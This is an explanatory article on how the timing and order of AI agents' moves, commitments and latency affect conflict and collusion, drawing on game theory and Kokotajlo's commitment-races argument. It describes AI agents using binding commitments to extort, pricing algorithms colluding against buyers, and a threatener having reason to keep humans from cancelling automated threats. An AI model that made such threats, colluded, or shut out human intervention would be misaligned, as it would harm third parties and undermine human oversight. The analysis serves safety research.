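# How the timing and order of AI agents' moves affect the risk of conflict

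## Order of moves, commitment and conflict: the basic ideas

The order in which AI agents move determines which of them can respond to the others' moves and which must choose without knowing them. An AI agent is a program that acts towards a goal with little human supervision, such as one that sets a shop's prices, bids in an auction, negotiates a contract or defends a computer network. When two agents have partly opposed aims, the order of their moves can determine whether they reach a settlement or damage each other. Most of the vocabulary for the subject comes from game theory, the mathematical study of situations ("games") in which an agent's best choice depends on what other agents choose.

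A strategy in a game is a complete plan that specifies an action for everything the other agents might do. An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per agent, such that no agent gains by changing its strategy while the others keep theirs. The protocol is the set of rules for who may act when, what each agent sees, and when a move becomes binding. The same two agents, with unchanged aims, can end up at different equilibria under different protocols.

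### Order as information

Game theorists call moves simultaneous when each player chooses without knowing the other's choice, even if they choose at different times. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* gives the example of two firms planning marketing campaigns. One firm may settle its campaign months before the other, but the game is simultaneous if neither knows the other's choice when it makes its own. Chess is sequential because each player sees the last move before replying. It would become simultaneous if the players called out moves on a shared board while isolated from each other.

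The same principle applies between computers, where the gaps are milliseconds. Suppose agent A commits to a move at 0 ms, and the message reporting it takes 40 ms to reach agent B. This delay between a move and the moment another agent can see it is called latency. If B commits at 30 ms, it acts later than A but without knowing A's move, so the moves are simultaneous. If B commits at 60 ms, after reading the message, the moves are sequential. In general, if the agents commit at times $t_A$ and $t_B$ and the latency is $\ell$, B can follow A only if $t_B > t_A + \ell$. A slower connection alone can therefore change the game. With a latency of 70 ms, B's move at 60 ms would be simultaneous with A's.

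The message also has to arrive early enough for B to use it. An agent's reaction lag is the total time it needs to see a move, decide, and have its reply take effect. If B needs 40 ms to see A's move, 15 ms to compute a reply, and 5 ms for the reply to register, its reaction lag is 60 ms, and any commitment of B's that takes effect less than 60 ms after A's move can't be a response to it. A language model that takes two seconds to answer has a lag of more than two seconds, however fast the connection.

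Fourny (2020), in *Games in Minkowski Spacetime*, stated the definition in exact physical terms. If Alice decides on Earth and Bob on Mars, and each decides before a light signal from the other could arrive, no information can have passed between them, so their game is simultaneous even if their clocks show different times. Fourny mentions high-frequency trading as an example on Earth, because the durations are so short.

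Running agents one after the other can make their moves look sequential when they are in fact simultaneous. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) had pairs of language models exchange one-sentence messages before each round of a repeated game. Their program called the models in sequence but held back the first model's message until the second had written its own, so neither model saw the other's message before writing.

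A protocol that hides what an agent did, but not when, may also reveal information its designer meant to conceal. *Timeability of Extensive-Form Games* (Jakobsen, Sørensen and Conitzer, 2015) describes a game in which a coin toss decides which of two players goes first, and each player wins a point for guessing correctly whether she was first. In the formal model, neither can do better than chance. But if the organiser asks one player at time 1 and the other at time 2, a player with a watch can tell whether she was first. Starting at a random time removes most of this problem. With 101 time slots, there is a 98% chance that the timing helps neither player. For some more complicated games, even an approximate fix would take impossibly long.

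### Commitment

A commitment is a choice or rule that an agent cannot later revoke, or can revoke only at a large loss. *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (Conitzer, 2016) uses a small game to show the effects of commitment. Each cell gives A's payoff, then B's.

| | B plays Left | B plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| **A plays Up** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| **A plays Down** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

If the moves are simultaneous, Up gives A more than Down whatever B does. B can work this out and plays Left, so both get 1. Suppose instead that A commits to Down and B sees this before choosing. B's best reply is then Right, and A gets 2 instead of 1. Merely announcing Down would achieve nothing, because A could switch to Up after B played Right and get 3. B would foresee the switch and play Left. The commitment works only if A cannot back out and B sees it before choosing. The agent that commits first in view of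 the other is the leader, and the agent that responds is the follower.

Commitment helped A here without hurting B, but the ability to commit can also be used to do harm. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Cooperative AI Foundation, calls the ability to make credible commitments "dual-use". An AI system could bind itself to erase private information after using it, a promise that people and organisations cannot reliably keep because they cannot forget at will. But ransomware also becomes more effective when the attacker can guarantee that victims who pay will get their files back, and an agent that can commit to carrying out a punishment can use that threat to extort others.

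Rigidity is a separate danger, even when a commitment has a defensible purpose. Hammond and colleagues cite Perimeter, or Dead Hand, a system the Soviet Union built to guarantee a nuclear launch if an attack incapacitated its leaders. Automation made the deterrent believable but left little chance of stopping the system once something had triggered it. Letting a human cancel a threat is a safeguard, but it makes the threat less credible, so the threatening side has a reason to keep humans from intervening. If several parties reason this way at once, they may enter a commitment race, in which each tries to bind itself before learning what the others have committed to.

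### The order of actions and the order of commitments

An agent that acts second can still be the leader if it has already committed to a rule that the other agent knows. Suppose seller B installs software on Monday that matches any rival's price within a second, and B cannot replace the software for a month. Seller A learns of the rule and sets a price on Tuesday. B's price comes after A's, but B is the leader because A has to choose knowing that B will match any price cut. Undercutting B therefore gains A little. Someone who saw only a log of the prices would wrongly conclude that A led.

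Economists have built this distinction into models of automated pricing. *Pricing with algorithms* (2022) treats quick response and temporary commitment as the two key features of pricing algorithms, and finds that together they lead to collusion. *Algorithmic collusion* (2021), a review of the research, describes a model in which one firm can change its price more often than its rival. The slower firm's price is in effect a short-term commitment, and the faster firm responds to it. A firm can therefore benefit from being slower. In *Delegate Pricing to Algorithms* (2026), firms do best by designing sluggish algorithms, which act as commitment devices and keep prices high for longer.

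All of these cases involve asynchronous updating, meaning that agents revise their actions at different times. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2021) examines what happens when one side updates much more often than the other. If a spam filter stays in place for months, spammers adapt their emails to it, and the filter's operator leads. If the operator retrains the filter every couple of hours while the spammers revise their emails once a week, the filter soon adjusts to each new batch of spam. The spammers then have to anticipate that adjustment when they write their emails, which makes them the leaders. Zrnic and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions on the losses and learning methods, play converges to the equilibrium in which the slower side leads.

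A faster agent thus tends to become the follower, which is sometimes the better position. Zrnic and colleagues found that in one standard model of classification, both sides preferred the decision-maker to be fast and to follow.

### Orders that nobody chose

**Latency.** In *Four Bridges* (Casey, Simeone and colleagues, 2026), four language models play a game that does not pause while a model is reasoning, and votes are final and immediately public. A slower model therefore gets fewer chances to decide and delivers fewer messages, and its messages may arrive after the game state they were written for has changed. It may also vote after the others' choices are public, even though nobody assigned it that position. Delay can also shift the advantage from one agent to another. In *ROAR* (2026), a benchmark built on multiplayer shooter games, GPT-5.4's score on the competitive level fell from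 0.54 in turn-based play to 0.33 in real time at 40 ms intervals, while two much smaller models kept their scores or improved slightly.

Software that runs several agents often calls them one at a time, in the order a programmer happened to list them. If each agent's output goes straight to the next agent, the agent at the top of the list moves first in every round. Lorè and colleagues prevented this by holding messages back. Without that step, the agents play a sequential game, and the developer may not notice.

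Firms deploy their agents when they are ready, so those that deploy later can study the agents already running. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) models a seller that deploys a learning algorithm and a rival that responds to it. This resembles a leader-follower game in which sellers choose algorithms instead of prices. Even if the first seller did not choose its algorithm in order to lead, prices end up near the monopoly level for a wide range of responses by the rival.

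### Conflict and collusion

For questions of timing, conflict is an outcome in which agents with partly opposed aims end up worse off than under a settlement available to all of them. Hammond and colleagues define it slightly more broadly, as any outcome between such agents that could be improved for one without harming another. By this definition, the simultaneous version of Conitzer's game ends in a mild conflict, because both players get 1 when A could have had 2 without leaving B worse off. Letting A move first removes this conflict.

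Conflict varies in severity. Suppose two agents could split 10 units evenly. In a wasteful contest, each spends 1 unit on faster hardware, hoping to claim first, but they still split the 10 evenly and each ends with 4. In a deadlock, each holds out for more than half, they reach no deal, and both get nothing. In mutual damage, each also carries out a threat that lowers the other's payoff by 3 units, so both end with −3. Mutual damage is the worst result in the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head for each other and each hopes the other will swerve. A split of 9 to 1 may be grossly unfair, but it is not conflict, because no other split would help one agent without hurting the other. A protocol can therefore reduce conflict and still give most of the gains to the faster agent.

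Collusion, in which sellers cooperate to keep prices above the competitive level at buyers' expense, is a different harm from conflict. Two sellers in a price war both lose profit, so for them a truce at high prices ends a conflict. An observer who measured only conflict between the sellers would count the truce as an improvement, even though buyers pay more.

A protocol that reduces conflict between sellers may also help them collude. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (Conjeaud, Abel and Kalogeratos, 2026) simulated two firms whose pricing algorithms learn by trial and error, and varied the probability that both would update at the same moment. More synchrony generally meant more collusion. Algorithms with no memory of past prices stopped colluding when synchrony was low, but those that could see the rival's current price colluded at almost any level of synchrony.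 Conjeaud and colleagues connect this to Western Australia, where the law has required petrol stations since 2001 to change prices simultaneously, once a day. Most research on that scheme points to higher prices and tacit collusion. Germany made petrol prices public without requiring simultaneous changes, and competition improved. This comparison agrees with the simulation, but it is suggestive at best because the two places differ in other ways.

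### What each kind of evidence can show

Game theorists can prove that an outcome follows from given payoffs and a given order of information, but not that real agents have those payoffs or reason as well as the proof assumes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one common reading of game theory as a body of mathematics that no observation could refute. Hammond and colleagues write that equilibrium analysis is static, while agents that keep adapting to one another can fall into cycles and feedback loops that never reach an equilibrium.

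Controlled experiments can change the timing and hold everything else fixed, so they provide the best evidence of cause, but it is harder to know how far their results generalize. Lorè and colleagues found that exchanging messages made models' choices steadier in 71 of 96 combinations of model, game and framing, and less steady in five, but all four of their models were small. Simulated commerce is closer to practice, but its designers choose the customers, costs and delays. Hammond and colleagues call for studies of how well such simulations match real deployments. Without those studies, a simulated market is better evidence that a mechanism can operate than of how often it does.

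Records from trading venues have precise timestamps and involve real money, and occasional rule changes allow before-and-after comparisons. But they cover only one kind of game, mostly between specialised trading programs, and provide little direct evidence about negotiation or threats. Incident records show that a failure has happened outside the laboratory, but they rarely isolate its cause, and they cannot be used to calculate a failure rate because nobody counts the days without incidents. In the crash of May 2010, US stocks lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes amid heavy automated trading. According to Hammond and colleagues, later studies concluded that high-frequency algorithms contributed to the crash but did not cause it.

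## Game theory: what changes when one agent moves first

Solving the same game with simultaneous moves and then with sequential moves isolates the effect of order, because the agents and their payoffs stay the same. With simultaneous moves, the solution is an equilibrium, in which agents may use mixed strategies, choosing their actions at random with fixed probabilities. With sequential moves, the solution is worked out backwards, starting with the follower's best reply to each move the leader could make and then finding the leader's best move given those replies. The examples here assume that each agent cares only about its own payoff, knows the other's payoffs and cannot take back a move. At first, they also assume that the follower sees the leader's move without error.

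### Chicken and the Stag Hunt

In Chicken, each agent either yields or insists. Each cell gives A's payoff, then B's.

| | B yields | B insists |
|---|---|---|
| **A yields** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A insists** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

If the agents move simultaneously, there are two equilibria in which one insists and the other yields, but nothing in the game determines which agent should yield. The only symmetric equilibrium is mixed. Suppose B yields with probability $p$. A then expects $3p + 1(1-p) = 1 + 2p$ from yielding and $4p$ from insisting, which are equal when $p = 1/2$. So each agent insists half the time, both insist with probability 1/4, and each expects a payoff of 2.

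If A moves first and B sees A insist, B yields, because yielding gives it 1 and insisting gives it 0. A therefore insists and gets 4, B gets 1, and the agents never crash. Their combined payoff rises from 4 to 5, but B gets less than the 2 it could expect from simultaneous play. So B has a reason to try to move first, and if both agents race to do so, they can crash again.

The Stag Hunt is a problem of trust. Two hunters who go after a stag together get 4 each. A hunter who goes after a hare gets 3 whatever the other does, and one who hunts the stag alone gets 0. If they choose simultaneously, it is an equilibrium for both to hunt stag, and also for both to hunt hare. Stag is the better choice for a hunter only if they think the probability that the other will choose it is above 3/4.

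Game theorists compare two such equilibria by risk dominance. In a game this small, this means multiplying together what each player would lose by departing from the equilibrium alone, and the equilibrium with the larger product is risk-dominant. A hunter who abandons the joint stag hunt loses 1, so the product is 1. A hunter who abandons the hare equilibrium loses 3, so the product is 9, and hare is risk-dominant. According to *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026), agents that learn independently and with some noise select the risk-dominant equilibrium rather than the one with the highest payoffs. Such agents would tend to settle on hare here, and each would get 3 instead of the 4 available from hunting stag together.

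Letting one agent move first solves the problem if the other sees the move. If the leader hunts stag, the follower does too, because it gets 4 instead of 3. If the leader hunts hare, the follower also hunts hare. The leader therefore chooses stag, and both get 4. Unlike in Chicken, neither agent cares which of them leads. This can work even if the follower sometimes misreads the move. If it mistakes stag for hare with probability $\varepsilon$ and acts on what it sees, the leader's expected payoff from stag is $4(1-\varepsilon)$, which is more than 3 as long as $\varepsilon$ is below 1/4.

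### The Prisoner's Dilemma and one-sided temptation

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each agent does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A defects** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Letting A move first doesn't change the outcome of a prisoner's dilemma played once. If B sees A cooperate, B gets 4 by defecting rather than 3 by cooperating, and if B sees A defect, B gets 1 rather than 0. B therefore defects whatever A does. A expects this and defects too, so each gets 1, as in simultaneous play.

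A conditional commitment changes the outcome. Suppose B acts second, but before A acts, B commits to cooperating if A cooperates and defecting if A defects, and A can verify this commitment. A now gets 3 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so it cooperates and both get 3.

B could also use this power to take most of the gains, by committing to reward A's cooperation only with probability $q$ and to defect otherwise. A expects $3q$ from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so it still cooperates when $q$ is slightly above 1/3. B then expects almost 3.67, while A expects barely more than the 1 it would get from mutual defection.

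The order of moves matters more when only one agent is tempted to defect. *Rethinking Priority Scheduling for Sequential Multi-Agent Decision Making in Stackelberg Games* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two agents, A and B, get 40 each if both cooperate. If A defects while B cooperates, A gets 80 and B gets 0. If B defects, both get 20 when A also defects and 0 when A cooperates. B therefore gains nothing by defecting when A cooperates.

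If B moves first, it expects A to defect and take the 80, so B does not cooperate and both get 20. The result is the same if they move simultaneously. If A moves first, B can see A cooperate and then cooperate too, so both get 40. The agent tempted to defect should therefore move first, because it cannot defect later if its move is irrevocable. Liu and colleagues also showed that when more agents move in sequence, changing the order typically changes the equilibrium. They trained a separate policy to choose the order during play, and it outperformed the comparison methods on simulated control tasks. Those tasks provide little evidence about agents with opposed aims.

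### Matching pennies and hidden randomness

In matching pennies, A and B each choose heads or tails. B wins 1 from A if the choices match, and A wins 1 from B if they differ. A network defender choosing which of two servers to guard faces a similar problem against an intruder choosing which to attack. If A and B move simultaneously, each picks heads or tails with equal probability and has an expected payoff of 0. If A chooses first and B sees the choice, B matches it and A loses 1 every time.

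Tossing a coin to choose its action helps A only if the result stays hidden until B has moved. Conitzer stresses the difference between committing to a mixed strategy, where the follower learns only the odds, and randomly selecting an action to commit to, where the follower learns the action itself. If A commits to even odds and hides the result, its expected payoff is again 0, whether or not B knows the odds.

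A partial leak of A's move hurts A less than a full one. Greinecker, Meier and Podczeck (2026), in *Sequential Equilibria in a Class of Infinite Extensive Form Games*, describe a version in which B receives a signal of A's move that is correct with probability $c$. If the stakes are the same for heads and tails, A's best play is still to randomise evenly. B follows the signal, and A's expected payoff is $(1-c) - c = 1 - 2c$. This is 0 if the signal is no better than chance ($c = 0.5$), −0.8 if it is right 90% of the time, and −1 if it is always right.

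Matching pennies is zero-sum, meaning one side's gain is always the other's loss. No outcome is worse for both sides than any other outcome, so the order of moves changes who wins but cannot by itself create conflict.

### Competition in quantities and prices

Economists' standard example of leadership is named after Heinrich von Stackelberg, who analysed it in 1934. Two firms sell an identical product and choose how much to produce. The price is 12 minus their total output, and production costs nothing. A firm whose rival produces $q$ does best by producing $(12-q)/2$.

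If both firms choose simultaneously, each produces 4, the price is 4, and each earns 16. If A chooses first and B sees its choice, A can work out that producing $q_A$ will lead B to produce $(12-q_A)/2$. A's profit is then $q_A(12-q_A)/2$, which is highest at $q_A = 6$. B then produces 3, the price falls to 3, and A earns 18 while B earns 9. If both firms commit to 6 because each believes it is moving first, total output is 12, the price is 0, and neither earns anything.

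A earns 2 more as leader than it does when the firms move simultaneously, and B earns 7 less. Their combined earnings therefore fall further below the 36 they could make by restricting total output to 6. Buyers benefit, because the price falls from 4 under simultaneous play to 3 with a leader, and to zero when both firms try to lead.

A firm that can commit only loosely gets part of the advantage of moving first. Suppose A can bind itself to produce at least 5 but settles the exact amount while B is choosing. B produces 3.5 and A produces the minimum of 5. A earns 17.5, which is between the 16 it gets with no commitment and the 18 with full commitment. Bizzotto, Hinnosaar and Vigier (2022) proved that the leader's payoff lies within those two bounds if its possible commitments divide its range of actions into separate intervals.

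When firms compete on price, moving second is often better. Suppose each firm sells $12 - 2p + r$ units, where $p$ is its own price and $r$ is its rival's. With simultaneous moves and no costs, both charge 4 and earn 32. If one firm sets its price first, it charges about 4.29 and earns about 32.1, while the other charges about 4.07 and earns about 33.2. Both firms gain, the follower more than the leader, and buyers face higher prices. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2011), in *Strategic delegation in a sequential model with multiple stages*, report a general rule for two firms that Gal-Or proved in 1985. The first mover earns more if a firm's best reply to an increase by its rival is to lower its own choice, as with quantities, and the second mover earns more if the best reply is to raise it, as with prices.

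Even when firms compete on quantity, a commitment made before the game can shift the advantage from the first mover to the second. In Lekeas and Stamatopoulos's model, each firm's owners first publicly set an incentive scheme that may reward their manager for output as well as profit. The managers then choose output in turn. With the same price rule and no costs, the first firm's owners add no reward for output, while the second firm's owners add 4 per unit. The first manager knows that the second will produce aggressively and so produces only 4 units. The second produces 6, the price is 2, and the profits are 8 and 12. The second firm's incentive scheme worked as an earlier commitment, which was more valuable than moving first. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos cite a 1991 result by Katz that delegation has no such value when rivals cannot observe the scheme.

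### When the ability to lead is worth having

Moving first helps in Chicken and quantity competition but hurts in matching pennies. The disadvantage disappears if the leader can commit to a mixed strategy. In *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, von Stengel and Zamir (2010) proved that in a two-player game with finitely many actions, such a leader gets at least as much as in the equilibria of the simultaneous game. This includes correlated equilibria, in which the players act on signals from a shared random source. The result assumes that the follower knows the committed probabilities and always chooses a best reply. If the follower is indifferent between replies, the leader may have several possible payoffs, so von Stengel and Zamir compare whole sets of payoffs.

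The leader can always commit to the mixed strategy it would have played in the simultaneous equilibrium. The follower's equilibrium strategy is still a best reply, so the leader can secure its equilibrium payoff if the follower breaks ties in its favour, and a different commitment may give it more. An agent that can only commit to a single action cannot do this in matching pennies, because the equilibrium there requires randomness.

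This guarantee protects only the leader. In Conitzer's two-by-two game, A gets 1 when both agents move simultaneously and 2 when it commits to Down, and B gets 1 either way. If A can also commit to probabilities, it can get nearly 2.5 by playing Down just over half the time and Up otherwise. B still prefers to reply with Right, but its payoff drops to just over 0.5, which is less than it gets when neither agent can commit. With three or more players, von Stengel and Zamir found that most of their conclusions no longer hold, so the theorem is little help in analyzing markets or networks with many agents.

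The best mixed commitment is also fragile, because it leaves the follower almost indifferent between its options. The follower usually sees only past actions and has to estimate the probabilities from them. *Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation* (Muthukumar and Sahai, 2019) proves that in most games that are not zero-sum, even a tiny amount of this uncertainty makes the textbook mixed commitment yield less than its theoretical payoff.

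Conitzer's game shows how large the loss can be. Suppose A plays Down exactly half the time, and B watches 101 rounds and replies to whichever action it saw more often. Half the time, B misjudges A's strategy and gives the reply that is worse for A. A's expected payoff is then 1.5, less than the 2 it would get by always playing Down. If A instead plays Down 60% of the time, B replies with Right about 98% of the time and A's expected payoff is about 2.36. Muthukumar and Sahai's general remedy is likewise to move the commitment far enough from the point of indifference that the follower will probably reply as intended. As the follower sees more rounds, the leader's payoff approaches the ideal.

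### Noise in what the follower sees

Leadership can fail for a different reason even when the leader uses a single action. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, argued that the slightest error in what the follower observes eliminates the first mover's advantage. Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, tested this argument on a game with the following payoffs in German marks. S is a firm's output in the leader-follower solution of a quantity game, and C is its output in the simultaneous-move solution.

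| | Follower plays S | Follower plays C |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader plays S** | 4.80, 2.40 | 1.60, 0.80 |
| **Leader plays C** | 6.40, 3.20 | 3.20, 4.80 |

The follower wants to match the leader's move. If the follower sees that move perfectly, the leader chooses S and gets a payoff of 4.80. If they move simultaneously, C is better for the leader whatever the follower does, so the leader chooses C and gets 3.20.

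Now suppose the follower receives a signal of the leader's move that is wrong 1% of the time. There is then no equilibrium in which the leader always plays S. If there were, the follower would know the leader's strategy, so it would treat a signal showing C as an error and play S anyway. The leader could then gain by switching to C, which would give it 6.40. In the only equilibrium without randomisation, both agents play C, as in the simultaneous game, and the follower ignores the signal. The argument works for any error rate above zero, however small.

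van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that Bagwell's conclusion depends on excluding mixed strategies. There is always a mixed equilibrium close to the leader's preferred outcome when the noise is small. In Huck and Müller's game with error rate $\varepsilon$, the leader plays S with probability $1-\varepsilon$. The follower always plays S after an S signal, and after a C signal it plays S with probability $(1-4\varepsilon)/(2-4\varepsilon)$.

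With 1% noise, the leader plays C 1% of the time. A C signal is then equally likely to be an error or a real C, so the follower can't dismiss it and responds to it by playing S about 49% of the time, which makes the leader indifferent between S and C. The leader's expected payoff is 4.78, almost the full 4.80. With 10% noise, it is 4.60.

A leader that sometimes slips by accident can get the same protection without randomising on purpose. Suppose the leader intends to play S but plays C by mistake 2% of the time, and the signal is still wrong 1% of the time. When the follower sees C, there is only about a one in three chance that the leader played S, so the follower does best to follow the signal and the leader keeps its advantage. Bagwell's argument applies most strongly to a leader so predictable that followers have no need to observe its move.

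In Huck and Müller's experiment, 120 economics students played the game for five rounds, each time with a new partner. With 1% noise, the number of leaders who chose S rose from 13 of 20 in the first round to 19 in the last. With 10% noise, it rose from 7 to 14. In a separate ten-round session with 10% noise, it rose from 3 of 11 to 9. After an S signal, followers in the noisy games played C in 16 of 212 cases, whereas in Bagwell's equilibrium they always play C. Followers mostly treated the signal as accurate, and leaders learned to rely on that.

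These results come from people playing a game with only two actions, and other learners may behave differently. Schlag (2001) analysed the noisy game under a wide variety of evolutionary and learning dynamics and found that almost all of them admit the equilibrium with no first-mover advantage. It is therefore unclear which equilibrium to expect from agents trained by trial and error, and it may depend on the learning rule.

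A small cost of observing the leader can reduce the first mover's advantage as much as noise can. *The Fragility of Commitment* shows that in many standard games, if the follower has to pay even a little to observe the leader, the equilibrium payoffs are the same as if it could not observe the leader at all. If the follower is already certain what the leader has done, it won't pay to look, and a leader that isn't observed has no reason to keep to the action that would give it the advantage. The advantage returns if the players are not perfectly rational and sometimes choose inferior actions.

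Some forms of leadership are less fragile than others. Bagwell showed that noise leaves only the unmixed equilibria of the simultaneous game, as long as the follower has a single best reply to each move. Those equilibria include the outcome in Chicken where the leader insists and the follower yields, as well as the joint stag hunt, so noise can't eliminate either one. It does remove the guarantee that the agents will reach them, because a follower in Chicken could now ignore the signal and insist, and two hunters could both stay with hare. For games with more players, Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996) proved in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games* that, outside special cases of the payoffs, at least one of the noise-free sequential outcomes survives approximately when the noise is small.

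### Agents that choose when to move

In many settings no protocol sets the order of moves, and the agents decide when to act. In 1990 the economists Hamilton and Slutsky proposed two models of this, each with an early and a late period. In the first, observable delay, the agents publicly commit to a period and then act in that order. In the second, action commitment, an agent that wants to move early must choose its action without knowing whether the other is also moving early.

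Under observable delay, each firm in the quantity game gets 16 if both choose the same period. If they choose different periods, the early firm gets 18 and the late firm gets 9. Early is better whatever the rival does, so both go early and move simultaneously. Both agents also choose early in Chicken if agents that move together play the mixed equilibrium, because moving early gives 2 instead of 1 against an early rival and 4 instead of 2 against a late one. The 1/4 chance of a crash therefore remains, although they could have avoided it by moving in different periods.

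In the price game, by contrast, a firm whose rival moves early earns 33.2 by waiting and 32 by also moving early, so one firm leads and the other is content to follow. In matching pennies, both players choose to move late. Players therefore choose a leader-follower order on their own only if the follower also prefers it to moving at the same time. A counterexample in Amir's (1995) *Endogenous Timing in Two-Player Games* shows that the order cannot be predicted just from each player's best reply consistently rising or falling with the other's action. Each player's payoff must also change in a consistent direction as the other's action increases.

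Action commitment is riskier because an agent can learn too late that another agent has also committed. The following table shows a simplified quantity game in which each firm either commits to the leader's output of 6 or waits.

| | B commits to 6 | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| **A commits to 6** | 0, 0 | 18, 9 |
| **A waits** | 9, 18 | 16, 16 |

This game has the same structure as Chicken, with committing in place of insisting. In its mixed equilibrium, each firm commits with probability 2/11, so both commit about 3% of the time, and each firm's expected payoff is about 14.7. The option to commit early leaves both firms worse off on average, since each would get 16 without it.

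Hamilton and Slutsky predicted that one firm would lead, but their model could not determine which. *Endogenous Stackelberg Leadership* (van Damme and Hurkens, 1996) uses risk dominance to identify the leader when firms have different costs. Suppose A pays 1 per unit to produce and B still pays nothing. If both commit to their leader quantities, 5 for A and 6.5 for B, the price is 0.50, so A loses 2.50 while B still earns 3.25. B also gains more than A from leading successfully. Risk dominance selects the equilibrium with the larger product of the two firms' losses from deviating alone. That product is 17.75 when B leads and 12.5 when A leads, so the lower-cost firm leads. van Damme and Hurkens proved that this also holds in the full game, where firms can commit to any quantity.

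People in laboratory experiments do not follow these predictions closely. In *To commit or not to commit*, an experiment on the action-commitment game, leader-follower equilibria were extremely rare. Players often reached the simultaneous-move outcome and sometimes colluded. Fonseca, Müller and Normann (2005), in *Endogenous timing in duopoly*, tested the observable-delay game, in which theory predicts that both firms move early, and found that a substantial proportion of players chose the late period. The theory explains what agents would gain from leading or waiting, but it does not reliably predict who will lead.

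### Safer orders by game

"Safer" in the table means less likely to end in conflict. In the last three games, the order of moves also affects who wins or what buyers pay.

| Game | Safer order | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Chicken | One agent first, in view of the other | The follower yields, so the 1/4 chance of a crash disappears, but the leader takes most of the gain |
| Stag Hunt | Either agent first, in view of the other | The follower joins the stag hunt, so the leader can choose stag without having to guess |
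| Prisoner's Dilemma, played once | No difference from action order alone | Both defect unless the second mover has already bound itself to reward cooperation |
| One-sided temptation | The tempted agent first | Its irrevocable move removes the chance to defect later |
| Matching pennies | Simultaneous, or a hidden random choice | A visible first move loses every time, though one side's loss is the other's gain |
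| Quantity competition | Simultaneous | A leader gains 2 and costs its rival 7, and two would-be leaders earn nothing; buyers prefer a leader |
| Price competition | One seller first | Both sellers earn more and the follower gains most, but buyers pay higher prices |

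## Game theory: races to commit first

If both agents in Chicken try to commit first, they enter a commitment race and may crash. Kokotajlo (2019) argued in *The "Commitment Races" problem* that advanced AI systems could enter such a race and lock themselves into a disastrous conflict. Kokotajlo published the argument on the Alignment Forum, a website where researchers discuss AI safety, and described its claims as strong but weakly held.

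### The argument step by step

Kokotajlo considers agents that choose actions only for their expected consequences. They do not care how their options came about, even if someone deliberately made those options worse to control them. Kokotajlo calls these agents both "bullies" and "cowards" because they threaten anyone who seems likely to give in without retaliating, and they give in to credible threats unless this would invite too many more. For example, a child might refuse to hand over lunch money because the bully would be back tomorrow. That reason for refusing is too weak when the stakes are very high or reputation matters little.

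Committing early is an advantage against an agent like this, as it is in Chicken. When two agents divide a pie, the first to commit to taking most of it leaves the other to choose between a small slice and a fight. A potential victim can protect itself by committing never to give in to threats, but only if it does so before the other agent commits to a threat. Both aggressive and defensive agents therefore have a reason to commit quickly.

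As with the order of moves, which commitment counts as "first" depends on what the agents know, and an agent can sometimes learn of a commitment without receiving a message. If it can simulate another agent's program, it may work out what the other will commit to before the other does so.

Learning about a rival can therefore leave an agent worse off. If B investigates A and finds that A has already insisted, B's best choice is to yield, which gives it 1. If B had insisted without looking and A had seen this, B would have got 4. Each agent gains by binding itself while it still knows little, although all of them would do better if everyone learned more first. Kokotajlo accepts that agents will weigh this pressure against the value of further thought, but expects them to commit much sooner than would otherwise be best, when they may still make mistakes that more thought would have prevented.

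Agents that commit without knowing about each other's commitments may make incompatible ones, even if they only want to defend themselves. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each bind themselves to punish anyone who demands too much. One defines a fair division by the Nash bargaining solution, the other by the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. When they meet years later, this difference locks them into all-out war.

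These two standards can clash. Suppose A and B have to divide 100 hours of computing time, and without a deal they get nothing. A can use at most 50 hours and B can use all 100. The Nash solution maximises the product of the two agents' gains, which gives them 50 hours each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each agent the same fraction of the most it could get, here two-thirds, so A gets about 33 hours and B about 67. If A has committed to the Nash solution and B to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, they claim about 117 hours between them. Each sees the other as the bully, and because neither can back down, they both get nothing.

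### Objections and replies

Kokotajlo argues that AI systems might make brutal threats or fight costly battles even though people today rarely do. An AI system could bind itself simply by changing its code, whereas few people can decide to pursue lifelong revenge and then do it. Other agents might also find an AI system's commitments easier to believe than a person's. Some AI systems might be too strong to retaliate against, and they might care little about reputation if they do not expect to meet other powerful agents. People do still fight, especially where no authority keeps order.

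One reader of the post objected that knowledge matters more than speed. The reader argued that a binding commitment gives up future options, so an agent that can bind itself should be far more hesitant to commit than a person, who can break an oath. In the reader's view, an agent that predicts consequences well can choose commitments it is unlikely to regret, so more powerful agents will usually beat weaker ones. Hammond and colleagues describe a related risk, that other agents may adapt to an agent that has bound itself to cooperate and exploit it.

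Kokotajlo agreed that knowledge matters but denied that it always brings power. If a poorly informed agent commits to getting its way or going to war, a better-informed agent that foresees this and cares only about consequences will accept the bad terms. Its foresight makes it the follower. The objection is stronger when agents are unsure how others will respond, because an early commitment may lead to a fight instead of a concession.

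Another critic argued that a sensible agent would not give in so predictably. Suppose two agents have $10 to divide, and one demands $6 when the other thinks $5 is fair. The other can accept with a probability slightly below 5/6. The demanding agent then expects slightly less than $5, so it gains nothing from the demand, however early it committed. But the deal collapses about one time in six. The policy also deters only agents that take it into account before they commit, and agents with different ideas of fairness may each refuse what the other considers a fair demand.

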